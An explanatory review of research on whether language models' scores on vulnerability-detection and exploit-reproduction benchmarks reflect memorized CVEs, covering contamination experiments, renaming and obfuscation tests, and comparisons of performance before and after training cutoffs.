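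The argument about functions does not depend on the 84 percent figure. Measuring exposure requires checking whether the training data included the tested function, in the tested version, with a correct label. The table shows how much the two experiments differed in this respect.

| | Evertz and colleagues | CWE-Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between training and test | The same functions with the same labels | The same CVE numbers, often with different functions or labels |
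| Repetition | Ten passes over the data | About one pass, with flawed examples repeated 15 to 20 times for three of the datasets |
| Code in the test | Single functions, cut off at 512 tokens | Flawed and patched versions with surrounding code |
| Result | F1 up by 0.08 to 0.11 at 20 percent leakage | No consistent advantage on seen CVEs |

Differences in repetition alone probably can't explain the gap, because the extra copies in CWE-Trace gave some flawed functions as much exposure as ten passes would.

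### Could CWE-Trace have detected memory?

CWE-Trace also tests for memorization from pretraining by comparing scores on CVEs from 2024 or earlier with scores on those from 2025. The eight models without fine-tuning averaged 44.3 percent on the older CVEs and 44.7 percent on the newer ones. Both averages are below 50 mainly because Qwen3-4B left many questions unanswered; the other seven models averaged 48.5 and 49.8 percent. Neither comparison shows the drop on newer CVEs that contamination should cause.

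The best model, CodeLlama, scored 52.1 percent overall, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the study can't show how much of a good score might come from recall. It does put an upper limit on how much these models recalled. A model that remembered both versions of a tenth of the older CVEs and guessed on the rest would score 55 percent on them. The highest score on the older CVEs was 51.3 percent, which by the same calculation corresponds to remembering fewer than 3 in 100.

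That limit applies only to memories precise enough to tell the two versions apart. A model that recognizes a famous function but not its fix will label both versions vulnerable and score 50 percent. Several models mostly gave one answer regardless of the code. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1 percent of the older flawed versions but cleared only 4.5 percent of the patched ones. GPT-4.1 mini flagged only 5.7 percent of the flawed versions but cleared 93.6 percent of the patched ones.

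The separate scores for flawed and patched code give a faint hint of recognition that the average hides. When the CVE was old, six of the eight models flagged flawed code more often, and seven wrongly flagged patched code more often. Most models therefore leaned slightly more towards "vulnerable" on older cases, whether or not the code contained the flaw. Vague recognition would have this effect, but so would a difference in the length or type of code between the two periods. Most of the shifts are a few points, so this is only a lead to follow up.

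Weakness classes provide another check for memorization, since a model that remembered a CVE record would often know its class. The researchers had models rank the possible classes for each flaw, then averaged one divided by the rank of the correct class, so a model that always ranked it first would score 100 percent. GPT-4.1 mini scored 5.79 percent on the older CVEs and 27.55 percent on those from 2025. Much of the difference arises because the newer set has only 19 classes, while the older set has 74. Still, the model's low score on the older CVEs suggests that it remembered few of their records.

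Fine-tuning did help with classes that a dataset covered heavily. VDISC labels only five weakness classes, and 15 of the older samples belonged to them. After training on VDISC, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1 each named the exact class for five more of these samples (33.3 percentage points), and Llama 3.1 for four more (26.7 points). Performance on other classes stayed flat or fell slightly.

Because the pattern also appeared on the 2025 CVEs, the models can't simply have memorized the training cases. They may have learned something about the five classes, or just learned to answer with one of them. A model that picked among the five at random would get 3 of the 15 right on average.

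Six of the eight models were small by current standards, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. One had 30 billion, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-4.1 mini. Larger models tend to memorize more and may be better at turning a partial memory into a correct answer. The null result therefore can't be extended to frontier models, which can already find many flaws.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

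Evertz and colleagues show that a model scores higher when it has memorized the answers. Their experiment doesn't show that models memorize such answers during pretraining, where the code and the verdict on whether it is vulnerable usually come from separate documents.

In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models that write, translate and summarize code. They compared cases where the pretraining data held only a test case's input, only its expected output, both in separate places, or both as a pair. Only pairs inflated scores. For StarCoder and a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, pairs raised the measured similarity to the reference answer by 5.6 to 21.8 percent in code generation. The researchers couldn't retrain models of that size, so they compared samples from the models' known training data with altered versions of the same samples. Some of the difference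 may come from the alterations.

An earlier vulnerability-detection experiment by McCully, Hastings and Xu (2024) fits this result. Their detectors used a separate component to convert code into numerical form, and they trained that component on samples the detector would later be given. The component learned from the code but not which samples were vulnerable, and performance didn't change significantly.

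Later training can also weaken the effect of contamination. Yang and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model from scratch with test pairs mixed into the data. When they tested it without fine-tuning, contamination raised its code-generation scores by 14 to 85 percent on one similarity measure. After large-scale fine-tuning on the task, the advantage mostly disappeared. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions with their answers into a pretraining run and found that the benefit grew with the number of repetitions, then faded as training continued on other data. With 144 repetitions, however, the benefit was still statistically significant after the model had trained on five times the amount of data usually recommended for its size.

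Direct copies of benchmarks seem to be rare in pretraining data, with some large exceptions. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) examined 83 software engineering benchmarks and found that an average of 0.7 percent of samples had leaked from the C/C++ benchmarks, but 100 percent had leaked from QuixBugs, a collection of small buggy programs. On APPS, a set of programming problems, StarCoder-7B solved leaked problems at 4.9 times the rate of problems that had not leaked. Leakage may not explain all of that difference, because popular problems may be both easier and more widely copied. A search for copied samples would also miss a blog post that explains the same flaw in other words.

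Many write-ups of Heartbleed go through the code line by line, so pretraining data repeatedly pairs the code with explanations of the flaw. Models are most likely to retain material that is both paired and repeated in this way. Neither *Chasing Shadows* nor CWE-Trace measured the effect of this combination on scores. Measuring it would require pretraining models with different numbers of write-ups about the same flaw, then testing them on both the flawed and the patched code.

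## Do scores fall when the code is renamed or obfuscated?

Scores often fall when researchers rename or obfuscate the code, but usually only slightly, and some models do better on the altered code. Even a clear fall doesn't prove that a model was recalling the original, because names also help a reader understand what a program does.

Renaming and obfuscating code preserve the program's behaviour, and so the flaw, but may stop a model from recognizing a known CVE. Le and colleagues saw a hint of this with ordinary programs, where models repeated fewer old outputs after renaming.

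### Renaming and scrambling

This invented function has the same kind of flaw as Heartbleed:

```c
uint8_t *echo_reply(uint8_t *msg, size_t received) {
    size_t claimed = (msg[1] << 8) | msg[2];
    uint8_t *reply = malloc(claimed);
    memcpy(reply, msg + 3, claimed);
    return reply;
}
```

It reads a length from two bytes of the message and copies that many bytes. It never compares `claimed` with `received`, the number of bytes that arrived. Consistent renaming gives each name one replacement and uses it everywhere:

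```c
uint8_t *f(uint8_t *a, size_t b) {
    size_t c = (a[1] << 8) | a[2];
    uint8_t *d = malloc(c);
    memcpy(d, a + 3, c);
    return d;
}
```

The function behaves exactly as before. A reader can still see that `c` comes from the message and sets the size of the copy, and that nothing checks it against `b`. Scrambling instead draws a new name for every occurrence:

```c
uint8_t *c(uint8_t *d, size_t a) {
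    size_t b = (d[1] << 8) | c[2];
    uint8_t *a = malloc(d);
    memcpy(b, f + 3, a);
    return c;
}
```

This code no longer compiles, and nobody can tell whether the length in the message is also the length of the copy, so the question "is this function vulnerable?" no longer has a right answer. A model that still reports a missing length check can't have traced the values. It may have recalled a similar case, or it may have guessed from the remaining code, since a `memcpy` just after two bytes are joined into a number looks suspicious whatever the variables are called.

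Consistent renaming and scrambling are easy to confuse. Asjad (2026) meant to scramble names in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* but at first renamed them consistently. A full draft of the paper therefore drew conclusions about data flow from code whose data flow was intact. Asjad then added a check that counts how many pairs of occurrences referring to the same value still share a name. Consistent renaming preserved all of these pairs, while scrambling preserved 28 percent in the first sample, slightly below the 32 percent expected by chance.

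Asjad's experiment tested whether a model could recover variable names in decompiled code, not whether it could find flaws. Decompiled code is C source that a tool reconstructs from a compiled program. The original names are gone by then, so the tool fills in placeholders such as `param_1` and `iVar1`. Asjad asked Claude Sonnet 5 to replace these with descriptive names, then measured how similar its names were to the programmer's own. On this measure, a good synonym scores only 0.17 to 0.20 above chance.

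The model worked on 25 textbook functions, which it had plausibly seen in training, and 20 new ones. Asjad wrote the new functions after settling the analysis plan and kept them unpublished until the paper came out. When the decompiler's output was unaltered, the model's names scored 0.110 above chance on the textbook functions and 0.072 on the new ones. The table shows how much similarity the model lost after each change, with 95 percent intervals, and negative numbers are gains.

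| Comparison | Textbook functions | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent renaming against unaltered code | −0.005 (−0.052 to 0.039) | 0.019 (−0.004 to 0.042) |
| Scrambling against consistent renaming | −0.003 (−0.064 to 0.064) | −0.020 (−0.049 to 0.008) |
| Scrambling against unaltered code | −0.008 (−0.053 to 0.043) | −0.001 (−0.034 to 0.030) |

None of these differs measurably from zero. (The abstract gives +0.001 for the effect of data flow on new functions, but the full results give the −0.020 shown here.) Gemini 3.6 Flash, tested on the same inputs, produced six more null results.

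A model whose answers survive scrambling is not necessarily recalling them from memory. The result was the same on the new functions, which no model could have memorized. Asjad suggests that both models may have worked from the operations instead. A variable that goes up by one each time round a loop is probably a counter, whatever its name. The experiment also can't detect effects below 0.056, roughly 30 percent of the distance between chance and a good synonym.

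### Obfuscation and flaw detection

The broadest experiment on flaw detection comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. They tested 15 models, from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 565 files written in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. Every file contained a known flaw. GPT-4o rewrote each file in 12 ways, which fall into three families:

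- *Layout* changes replace names, delete comments, strip formatting, turn one kind of loop into another, or move part of the program into assembly or a second language.
- *Data-flow* changes hide constants behind calculations, break up strings, and group, split or reorder variables.
- *Control-flow* changes add conditions that always come out the same way, flatten the program's branches into one large loop, or "virtualize" the code, which means translating it into an invented instruction set and adding an interpreter to run it.

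A model succeeded if it reported the right type of flaw, even among several wrong ones. These are the success rates of four models on the 143 C files, which came from PrimeVul:

| Model | Original | Renamed | Comments deleted | Virtualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

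Renaming cut GPT-4o's success rate by more than half but nearly doubled Qwen2.5-32B's. The counts are small, and GPT-4o's drop amounts to about 13 files. PrimeVul consists of published CVEs, so GPT-4o could have relied on familiar names, but the experiment included no unpublished files for comparison.

Across all models and rewrites, gains nearly cancelled out losses, leaving a net loss of 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points depending on the language. In C, a rewrite made a model miss a flaw it had found before in 8.4 percent of cases, and find one it had missed in 7.1 percent. The figures were 9.2 and 6.4 percent for C++, 7.5 and 6.7 percent for Python, and 10.7 and 8.1 percent for Solidity.

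Virtualization had the largest effect, with an "attack success rate" of about 80 percent on the C and C++ files in Li and colleagues' tests. This rate appears to be the share of previously detected flaws that models missed after the code was rewritten. Mixing in a second language came next, at about 75 percent. Such large drops are weak evidence of memorization, because virtualized code is also very hard to analyse for someone who has never seen the original. GPT-4o may also have removed or changed some flaws by mistake when rewriting the code, and that risk is greatest for the most complicated rewrites.

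Li and colleagues think some rewrites helped models by removing misleading cues. This is plausible for comments, which may describe what the code should do rather than what it does. But the rewrites may also have made models more likely to flag code because it looked strange. Every file had a flaw, so flagging more files could raise a model's score but not lower it. When any report of a flaw counted as a success, Qwen2.5-14B's score on the C files rose from 0.39 to 0.80 after renaming. Testing the patched versions too would have shown how much of this increase came from indiscriminate flagging.

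They also found that models trained to reason step by step did better on the original code but, in the Qwen and Llama families, lost more detections after obfuscation. Memorization could explain this pattern, but these models may also have lost more detections because they had more to start with.

Two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and Codex running GPT-5-Codex, generally found more of the flaws than the plain models, with or without obfuscation. But the agents were tested on only 40 of the files, chosen because the plain models' results on them had changed the most. Files chosen for extreme results tend to give less extreme ones when another system is tested on them, so the comparison is weak evidence that agents are more robust. The paper describes the agents as "substantially more robust" in one place and almost equally affected in another.

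### Small edits to unpublished code

Renaming can change a model's verdict even when the model has no particular case to remember. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, introduced SecLLMHolmes, a test framework with 228 code scenarios and 17 ways of prompting. They wrote 48 scenarios by hand, took 30 from real CVEs, and made the other 150 by altering the handwritten ones to test whether small edits would change a model's answer.

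Some edits should have made no difference, such as adding whitespace, inserting a useless function, or choosing random new names. Others were meant to mislead the models. For example, the researchers renamed a harmless variable to `buffer`, called an unsafe function "non_vulnerable", or added a dangerous library function but used it safely. After such edits, GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, gave wrong answers in 17 percent of cases, and Google's PaLM 2 did so in 26 percent.

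Neutral names caused little of this damage. The paper reports detailed results for 14 combinations of model and prompt, covering five models. Random new names for functions or their parameters turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 15 of 336 cases, or 4 percent. Some of these changes may be noise, because GPT-4 and one version of PaLM 2 sometimes changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question. Names that described an unsafe function as safe turned correct answers wrong in 56 of 168 cases, or 33 percent. GPT-4 did better than most, with 3 of 36.

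These handwritten programs were new, so the models can't have memorized them. The models used names as evidence of what the code does, and misleading names led to wrong answers.

### Lost memory or lost information?

The main objection to the renaming test is that renaming also removes useful information, so a score may fall even if the model never memorized the code. In the invented function above, a reader can infer from the name `claimed` that the sender chose the number and might be lying, and from `received` what to compare it with. After renaming, the reader has to work out both from the code, which is harder even for a model that has never seen the function.

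How much renaming lowers scores depends on the task. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested GraphCodeBERT, a small code model that predates ChatGPT. One task was to find the Java function that matched an English description among 999 wrong ones. The model's score, the average of one divided by the rank of the right function, fell from 70 to 17 percent when random strings replaced all the names. The other task was to decide whether two pieces of Java code did the same thing, and there F1 fell only from 95 to 87 percent.

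The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each altered dataset, so unfamiliarity with odd names can't explain much of the loss. Scores fell most on the search task because names share words with English descriptions. Renaming probably also makes some flaws harder to detect than others. A missing permission check is hard to spot without knowing that `isAdmin` is about permissions, while a second call to `free` on the same pointer is wrong whatever the pointer's name.

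Newer models still depend on names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* that current models generally did worse as the researchers removed names or made them misleading, and that the models' answers often matched what a misleading name suggested. Neither special prompts nor fine-tuning eliminated this dependence. The effect was smaller when the model could get the answer from nearby code alone, such as when inferring a variable's type.

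The scoring method can also produce a false drop. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) had models write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system behaves. TLA+ lets a program called a model checker explore every state of a small version of the system, and so confirm that renaming hasn't changed the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a correct specification in 28.3 percent of attempts with the original names and 18.2 percent with random ones. GPT-5's rate fell from 9.2 to 7.0 percent.

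Opus's ten-point fall after renaming may be due to names missing from the task descriptions rather than to memorization, the usual explanation. The grader required exact names for certain constants and properties, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the description given to the model left out at least one of them. A model could sometimes guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not its random replacement, `Octvcq`.

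Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by behaviour, ignoring names, on the 90 tasks where this was possible. Opus's score fell from 38.4 to 35.3 percent after renaming, and GPT-5's stayed at 10.9 percent. The 95 percent interval for Opus's drop runs from −0.9 to 7.3 points, so renaming may have lowered its score by several points or not at all. A vulnerability test could have the same grading problem if the answer key still lists the old function names, or if the grader looks for the word "heartbeat" in the explanation.

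### Comparing old and new cases

A tester can separate memory from lost information by applying the same renaming to cases disclosed after the model's training cutoff. The model can't remember those, so any fall must come from the loss of names and other side effects of renaming. If older cases fall by more, memory may explain the excess. With S for the score, the calculation is a difference of differences:

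excess drop = (S_old, original − S_old, renamed) − (S_new, original − S_new, renamed)

The numbers in this example are made up:

| | Original | Renamed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases from before the cutoff | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| Cases from after the cutoff | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Excess drop | | | 8 points |

The second row suggests that 10 of the 18 points are an ordinary effect of renaming. Without that row, a tester might attribute all 18 to memory. The two groups don't have to be equally difficult, because the calculation compares drops in score, not the scores themselves.

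The comparison assumes that older and newer cases are equally sensitive to renaming. If the older cases come from well-kept projects with clear names, their scores will fall more when the names are removed, and the extra drop would be mistaken for memorization. Different starting scores also complicate the comparison. Scores on the newer cases fell by 18 percent. The same proportional loss would lower the older cases' score by 12.7 points, so only 5.3 points of their drop would be excess. Taking old and new cases from the same projects and weakness classes would reduce the first problem, and reporting both absolute and proportional drops would expose the second.

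Comparing the drops for older and newer cases also takes far more cases than measuring a simple score. Suppose that renaming turns 22 percent of the older cases from right to wrong and 4 percent from wrong to right, with 16 and 6 percent for the newer cases. These figures match the drops in the table. With 100 cases in each group, the 8-point difference between the drops would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Detecting it with 80 percent probability at the usual 5 percent significance level would take about 540 cases in each group. Few models have a cutoff early enough for that many well-documented flaws to have appeared since.

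No vulnerability study found so far uses this control, although one may exist. Bisharat and colleagues come closest, but they used fine-tuning rather than dates to determine which cases a model had seen. They split the TLA+ tasks into two halves and fine-tuned one copy of a model on each half. Across the two copies, the seen and unseen groups therefore contained the same tasks and couldn't differ in difficulty or in the quality of their names.

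They used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 4 31B and graded by behaviour. All figures are in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from having trained on a task | 7.6 (3.8 to 12.0) | 8.0 (3.6 to 12.9) |
| Drop after renaming, unseen tasks | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) |
| Excess drop on seen tasks | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

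On the tasks it had seen, Qwen's total drop was 8.2 points, the sum of the last two rows. More than half of that drop was unrelated to memory of the task. For Gemma, most of the drop was excess. Both excesses are in the direction expected from memory, but neither is clearly different from zero, even though each model had trained on the test tasks three times.

Pretraining data seldom pairs a file with the test question. Bisharat and colleagues fine-tuned models on the files without the questions and found no effect on correctness, but these models solved too few tasks for an effect to be detectable.

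Asjad's experiment allows a similar comparison, with textbook functions as the old cases. Scrambling barely changed the naming score in either group, so the textbook functions showed no extra drop. This is weak evidence about ordinary renaming, because a decompiler's placeholder names carry almost no meaning to begin with.

### Recognition without names

An unchanged score after renaming doesn't rule out memorization, because a model may recognize a famous flaw by its structure. After consistent renaming, Heartbleed's code still has its distinctive message layout and two nearly identical functions, which might be enough for a model trained on dozens of explanations of the bug to recognize it.

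Models can recognize familiar code without its names. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested whether models could identify well-known algorithms in source code. Removing the names lowered recall (the share of implementations found) by only 4 to 5 percentage points and raised precision. But an algorithm has many implementations, so identifying one is closer to recognizing a learned general pattern than to remembering a particular text.

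Bisharat and colleagues have more direct evidence. They compared how predictable each reference specification was to the copy of Qwen that had trained on it and to the copy that hadn't. Training raised the average log-probability per token by 0.34 with the original names and by 0.18 with random names that neither copy had seen. On the keywords, operators and other tokens that renaming doesn't change, renaming reduced the gain from 0.31 to 0.24, leaving about three quarters of it. The model had learned the structure of those particular specifications as well as their names.

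*Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) describes a method for finding out whether a piece of code was in a model's training data. It makes small changes that preserve the code's behaviour, such as renaming, and assumes that the model's predictions stay stable for code it trained on and vary more for other code. The renaming test assumes the opposite, treating a drop in score as the sign of memorization. Both assumptions can hold in different cases, since a faint memory may depend on a distinctive name while a strong one survives without it. If so, renaming would detect recall of moderately known flaws but miss it for the most famous ones.

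Another weakness of agent tests is that a remembered solution can still work after the code is changed. *Capture the Flags* (2026) introduces a tool that generates variants of hacking exercises through changes such as adding loops, conditions, functions and comments. Every change preserves behaviour, so the attack that solves the original also solves all of its variants. This makes the variants comparable, but an agent that recognizes the exercise and remembers a published solution can use it on each of them.

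Stronger obfuscation would also hide the code's structure, but the virtualization results show that it makes the code much harder to analyse. Transplanting a flaw into a program that is new to the model avoids some of this trade-off, because the surrounding code still reads normally.

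## Do models do worse on vulnerabilities disclosed after their training cutoff?

In the comparisons published so far, models usually do about as well on vulnerabilities disclosed after their training cutoff as on older ones, and some do slightly better. But most of these comparisons had too few new vulnerabilities to detect anything except a large drop in performance, and the new ones may have been easier. The latest models are even harder to test this way, because their training data extends past the newest vulnerabilities in many benchmarks.

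A tester can sort the test cases by disclosure date and score the model separately on those from before and after its training cutoff. This requires no access to the training data and no changes to the code. The model can't have read advisories written after its cutoff, so a lower score on the later cases may mean that memory helped with the earlier ones. CWE-Trace made this comparison and found no drop, but the models it tested scored close to chance.

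The difference between the two scores has two parts:

score before − score after = help from memory + difference in difficulty

If the later cases are easier, the second part is negative and can hide the first. The method also assumes that the developer's stated cutoff is accurate and that nothing useful about the later flaws was public before that date.

### CyberGym's before-and-after test

The largest comparison is in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. All the flaws come from OSS-Fuzz and were disclosed between January 2017 and 21 April 2025.

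In the main task, an agent receives the source code from just before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to write a PoC. The typical task has a 24-word description and nearly 390,000 lines of code. The agent can try its PoC on the flawed program and revise it. The agent succeeds if the PoC crashes the flawed version but not the fixed one. The researchers compiled both versions with sanitizers, built-in checks that stop a program when it misuses memory.

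Wang and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing success rates before and after the training cutoff for the four models with more than 50 post-cutoff tasks. The table adds an approximate 95 percent interval for each change, calculated from their counts.

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change in points (95% interval) | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | +0.6 (−6.5 to +7.7) | 0.87 |
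| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | −4.1 (−8.2 to 0.0) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | +0.2 (−5.0 to +5.4) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | +0.4 (−2.4 to +3.2) | 0.77 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that contamination had limited impact. They also argued that the low success rates show that models can't simply retrieve the answers. The highest success rate in the paper was 22.0 percent, which GPT-5 reached with high reasoning effort on a subset of 300 tasks.

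Remembering a vulnerability's advisory would help a model little on the main task, because the description already gives the flaw's approximate location, type and cause, which is most of what the model could recall from the advisory. To gain much more from memory, the model would have to remember the input that triggers the flaw.

A harder version of the task withholds the description, so remembering where the flaw is should help much more. In this version, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5 percent of all the flaws and 5 of the 142 disclosed after its cutoff, which is also 3.5 percent. That is some evidence against recall, but with so few successes, the true rate for these later flaws could be from about 1.5 to 8 percent.

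CyberGym also contains few flaws as famous as Heartbleed. OpenSSL supplies 2 of its tasks, while GNU Binutils, a set of programming tools, supplies 103 and Ghostscript, a document interpreter, supplies 88. If a model had memorized 14 well-known cases among 1,400 older tasks and would otherwise have failed all 14, its score on the older tasks would rise by only one percentage point.

The agents also found 34 zero-days. Nine came from the main task, in which 759 of the agents' inputs also crashed the supposedly fixed programs. The researchers ran those inputs on the latest versions, where 35 still caused crashes, and traced these to nine previously unknown flaws. They then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 projects without a description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 found 7 new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. The models can't have recalled write-ups of these flaws, but they may have trained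 on the flawed code, since the first nine flaws had been in their projects for at least 969 days on average.

### How large a fall could CyberGym have missed?

GPT-4.1's result shows how little "no significant difference" can exclude. Its success rate fell by 4.1 points, from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The standard error of that difference is:

√(0.097 × 0.903 / 1,365 + 0.056 × 0.944 / 142) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

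A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the data are consistent with a fall of 0 to 8 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 142 newer tasks, of which GPT-4.1 solved 8.

This simple formula is imprecise when the counts are so small. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives a range from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 1.2. A large effect remains possible by either calculation. If the two groups were equally difficult, a fall of 8 points would mean that more than four fifths of GPT-4.1's successes on older flaws came from memory, while a fall of zero would mean that none did.

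A larger sample would narrow this range. A tester with 1,365 older tasks would need about 410 newer ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 6 percent. That is nearly three times as many newer tasks as GPT-4.1 had.

The results for the other three models show no sign of a fall, but they don't rule one out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval includes a fall of 6.5 points, more than half its success rate on older tasks. A fall at the lower end of o4-mini's interval would reduce its success rate to zero. The four results also aren't independent, because the models were tested on mostly the same newer tasks.

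### Newer models and the CyberGym audit

Scores have since risen far too high for low success to count as evidence against memorization. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, ran GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on all 1,507 tasks, and it passed 85.3 percent. The agent had up to four hours per task and no step limit, whereas the original agents stopped after 100 steps, so the improvement isn't all due to the model.

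Splitting CyberGym tasks by date can no longer show how much of a recent model's score comes from memory, because the newest task dates from April 2025. According to the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has a training cutoff in May 2025 and GPT-5.2 in August 2025, so CyberGym has no post-cutoff tasks for either model.

GLM-5.3's results do help answer a different question, whether the newer tasks are harder. CyberGym combines 1,368 tasks from ARVO, an existing collection of OSS-Fuzz flaws that runs to July 2024, with 139 more recent ones that its builders gathered themselves. GLM-5.3 passed 84.6 percent of the ARVO tasks and 92.1 percent of the recent ones. The difference of 7.4 points has a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

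If GLM-5.3's training data extends past April 2025, as is likely for a 2026 model, it could have included both groups. The model's higher score on the recent tasks then suggests that those tasks are easier or have better materials. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's post-cutoff tasks appear to come from this recent group. A model could therefore score equally well on tasks from before and after its cutoff even if memorization raised its score on the older ones.

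Wang and colleagues checked for a difference in difficulty by comparing the lengths of the PoCs that OSS-Fuzz generated, since agents find long inputs harder to construct. The lengths were similar before and after the cutoffs. But length is only one source of difficulty, and GLM-5.3's results are a reason to doubt that the groups are equally hard. Those results can't be used to correct GPT-4.1's score, because the tasks that a model with an 85 percent pass rate fails may differ from those that a model with a 10 percent pass rate fails.

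The main purpose of the audit was to check whether each task's description, crash report, patch and program versions concern the same flaw. Ding and Wu found inconsistencies in 338 tasks, or 22.4 percent:

- In 205 tasks, the "fixed" program still contains a flaw that fits the description. An agent that triggers it may crash both versions and fail the task.
- In 110 tasks, the description and patch concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report.
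- In 14 tasks, only the description is misleading, and in 9, only the patch is wrong.

A language model assigned most of these labels in two separate rounds, and experts settled the 107 disagreements. A blind review overturned two of 90 labels on which the rounds had agreed. The total is therefore an estimate, and both rounds could have made the same mistakes.

An agent can also pass a task without reproducing the intended flaw. In one task from HarfBuzz, a library that lays out text, the target was a flaw in the code that reads one kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input triggered a different flaw, a missing check in the parser for another font format. The input passed because the developers had also added that check between the two versions.

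Ding and Wu judged that 89 of GLM-5.3's 1,286 passes triggered the wrong flaw and that the evidence for another 10 was insufficient. Excluding all 99 lowers its score to 78.8 percent. A language model decided the less obvious cases, and nobody has independently validated its verdicts.

These errors also affect the comparison by date. A pass is counted as before or after the cutoff based on the intended flaw, even if the agent triggered a different flaw with a different disclosure history. GPT-4.1 solved only 8 of the newer tasks, so one or two such passes would noticeably change its rate. The audit doesn't report how many of the inconsistent tasks involve older or newer flaws, so we can't tell which way any bias runs.

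### Java methods by publication date

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) makes a similar comparison for labelling tests. Its dataset contains 30,637 Java methods linked to 1,740 CVEs. Of these methods, 5,281 are vulnerable, 4,964 are patched versions and the rest are other code. The comparison by date uses CVEs published since July 2023, split at each model's training cutoff.

To limit costs, the study ran the commercial and larger open models on a sample of 200 methods. It reported F1 on the whole sample and on the "clean" part, which contains methods from CVEs published after the cutoff.

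| Model | Stated cutoff | F1, whole sample | F1, clean part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek V3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |

The paper's text says that all four of these models gained on the clean part, but its table shows that DeepSeek V3 lost slightly. Three weaker models also gained. CodeLlama's score didn't change, as expected, because its July 2023 cutoff leaves almost nothing to exclude.

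Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older cases are harder variants rather than easy ones to memorize. That could be true, but the differences may also be noise. If the sample resembles the full dataset, Claude Sonnet 4's clean part contains about 80 methods, roughly 14 of them vulnerable. Finding one more of those 14 would raise F1 by about 0.05, more than the gain in the table. F1 also tends to rise with the share of vulnerable methods, so a larger share in the clean part could raise it without any change in the model's ability.

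Even a real gain on vulnerabilities disclosed after the cutoff wouldn't rule out memorization. Suppose a model would score 0.40 on older cases and 0.50 on newer ones without memorization, and memorization raises the first score to 0.45. The model still does better on the newer cases, although memorization helped it on the older ones.

The date split had a much larger effect on UniXcoder, one of the small models that the researchers trained themselves. Its F1 was 0.446 when they divided the methods at random between training and test. That fell to 0.171 when the model trained on CVEs from before 2023 and was tested on those from July 2023 onwards. Keeping whole projects out of the training data had a smaller effect than the date split, lowering F1 from 0.446 to 0.298. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B barely changed under the date split, from 0.341 to 0.335, but fell to 0.062 when tested on projects kept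 out of its training data.

UniXcoder's drop, at least on unfamiliar projects, is more likely due to their unfamiliar style and interfaces than to the loss of near-copies of the test methods from its training data. When Szolnoki and Antal tried to remove near-copies before splitting at random, the result was equivalent to that of the ordinary random split. A drop after a certain date can likewise come from a change in the kind of code, even if the model hasn't memorized any particular case.

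### Better scores after the cutoff

*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026) found that models did slightly better on newer CVEs. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash how urgently an organisation should deal with known flaws, rather than asking them to find flaws.

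The researchers chose 192 CVEs from before August 2023 and 192 from after November 2023. They gave the models public descriptions of each flaw and asked four questions: whether attackers were exploiting it, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it could do, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. With three models, twelve ways of prompting and four questions, there were 144 average scores for each period.

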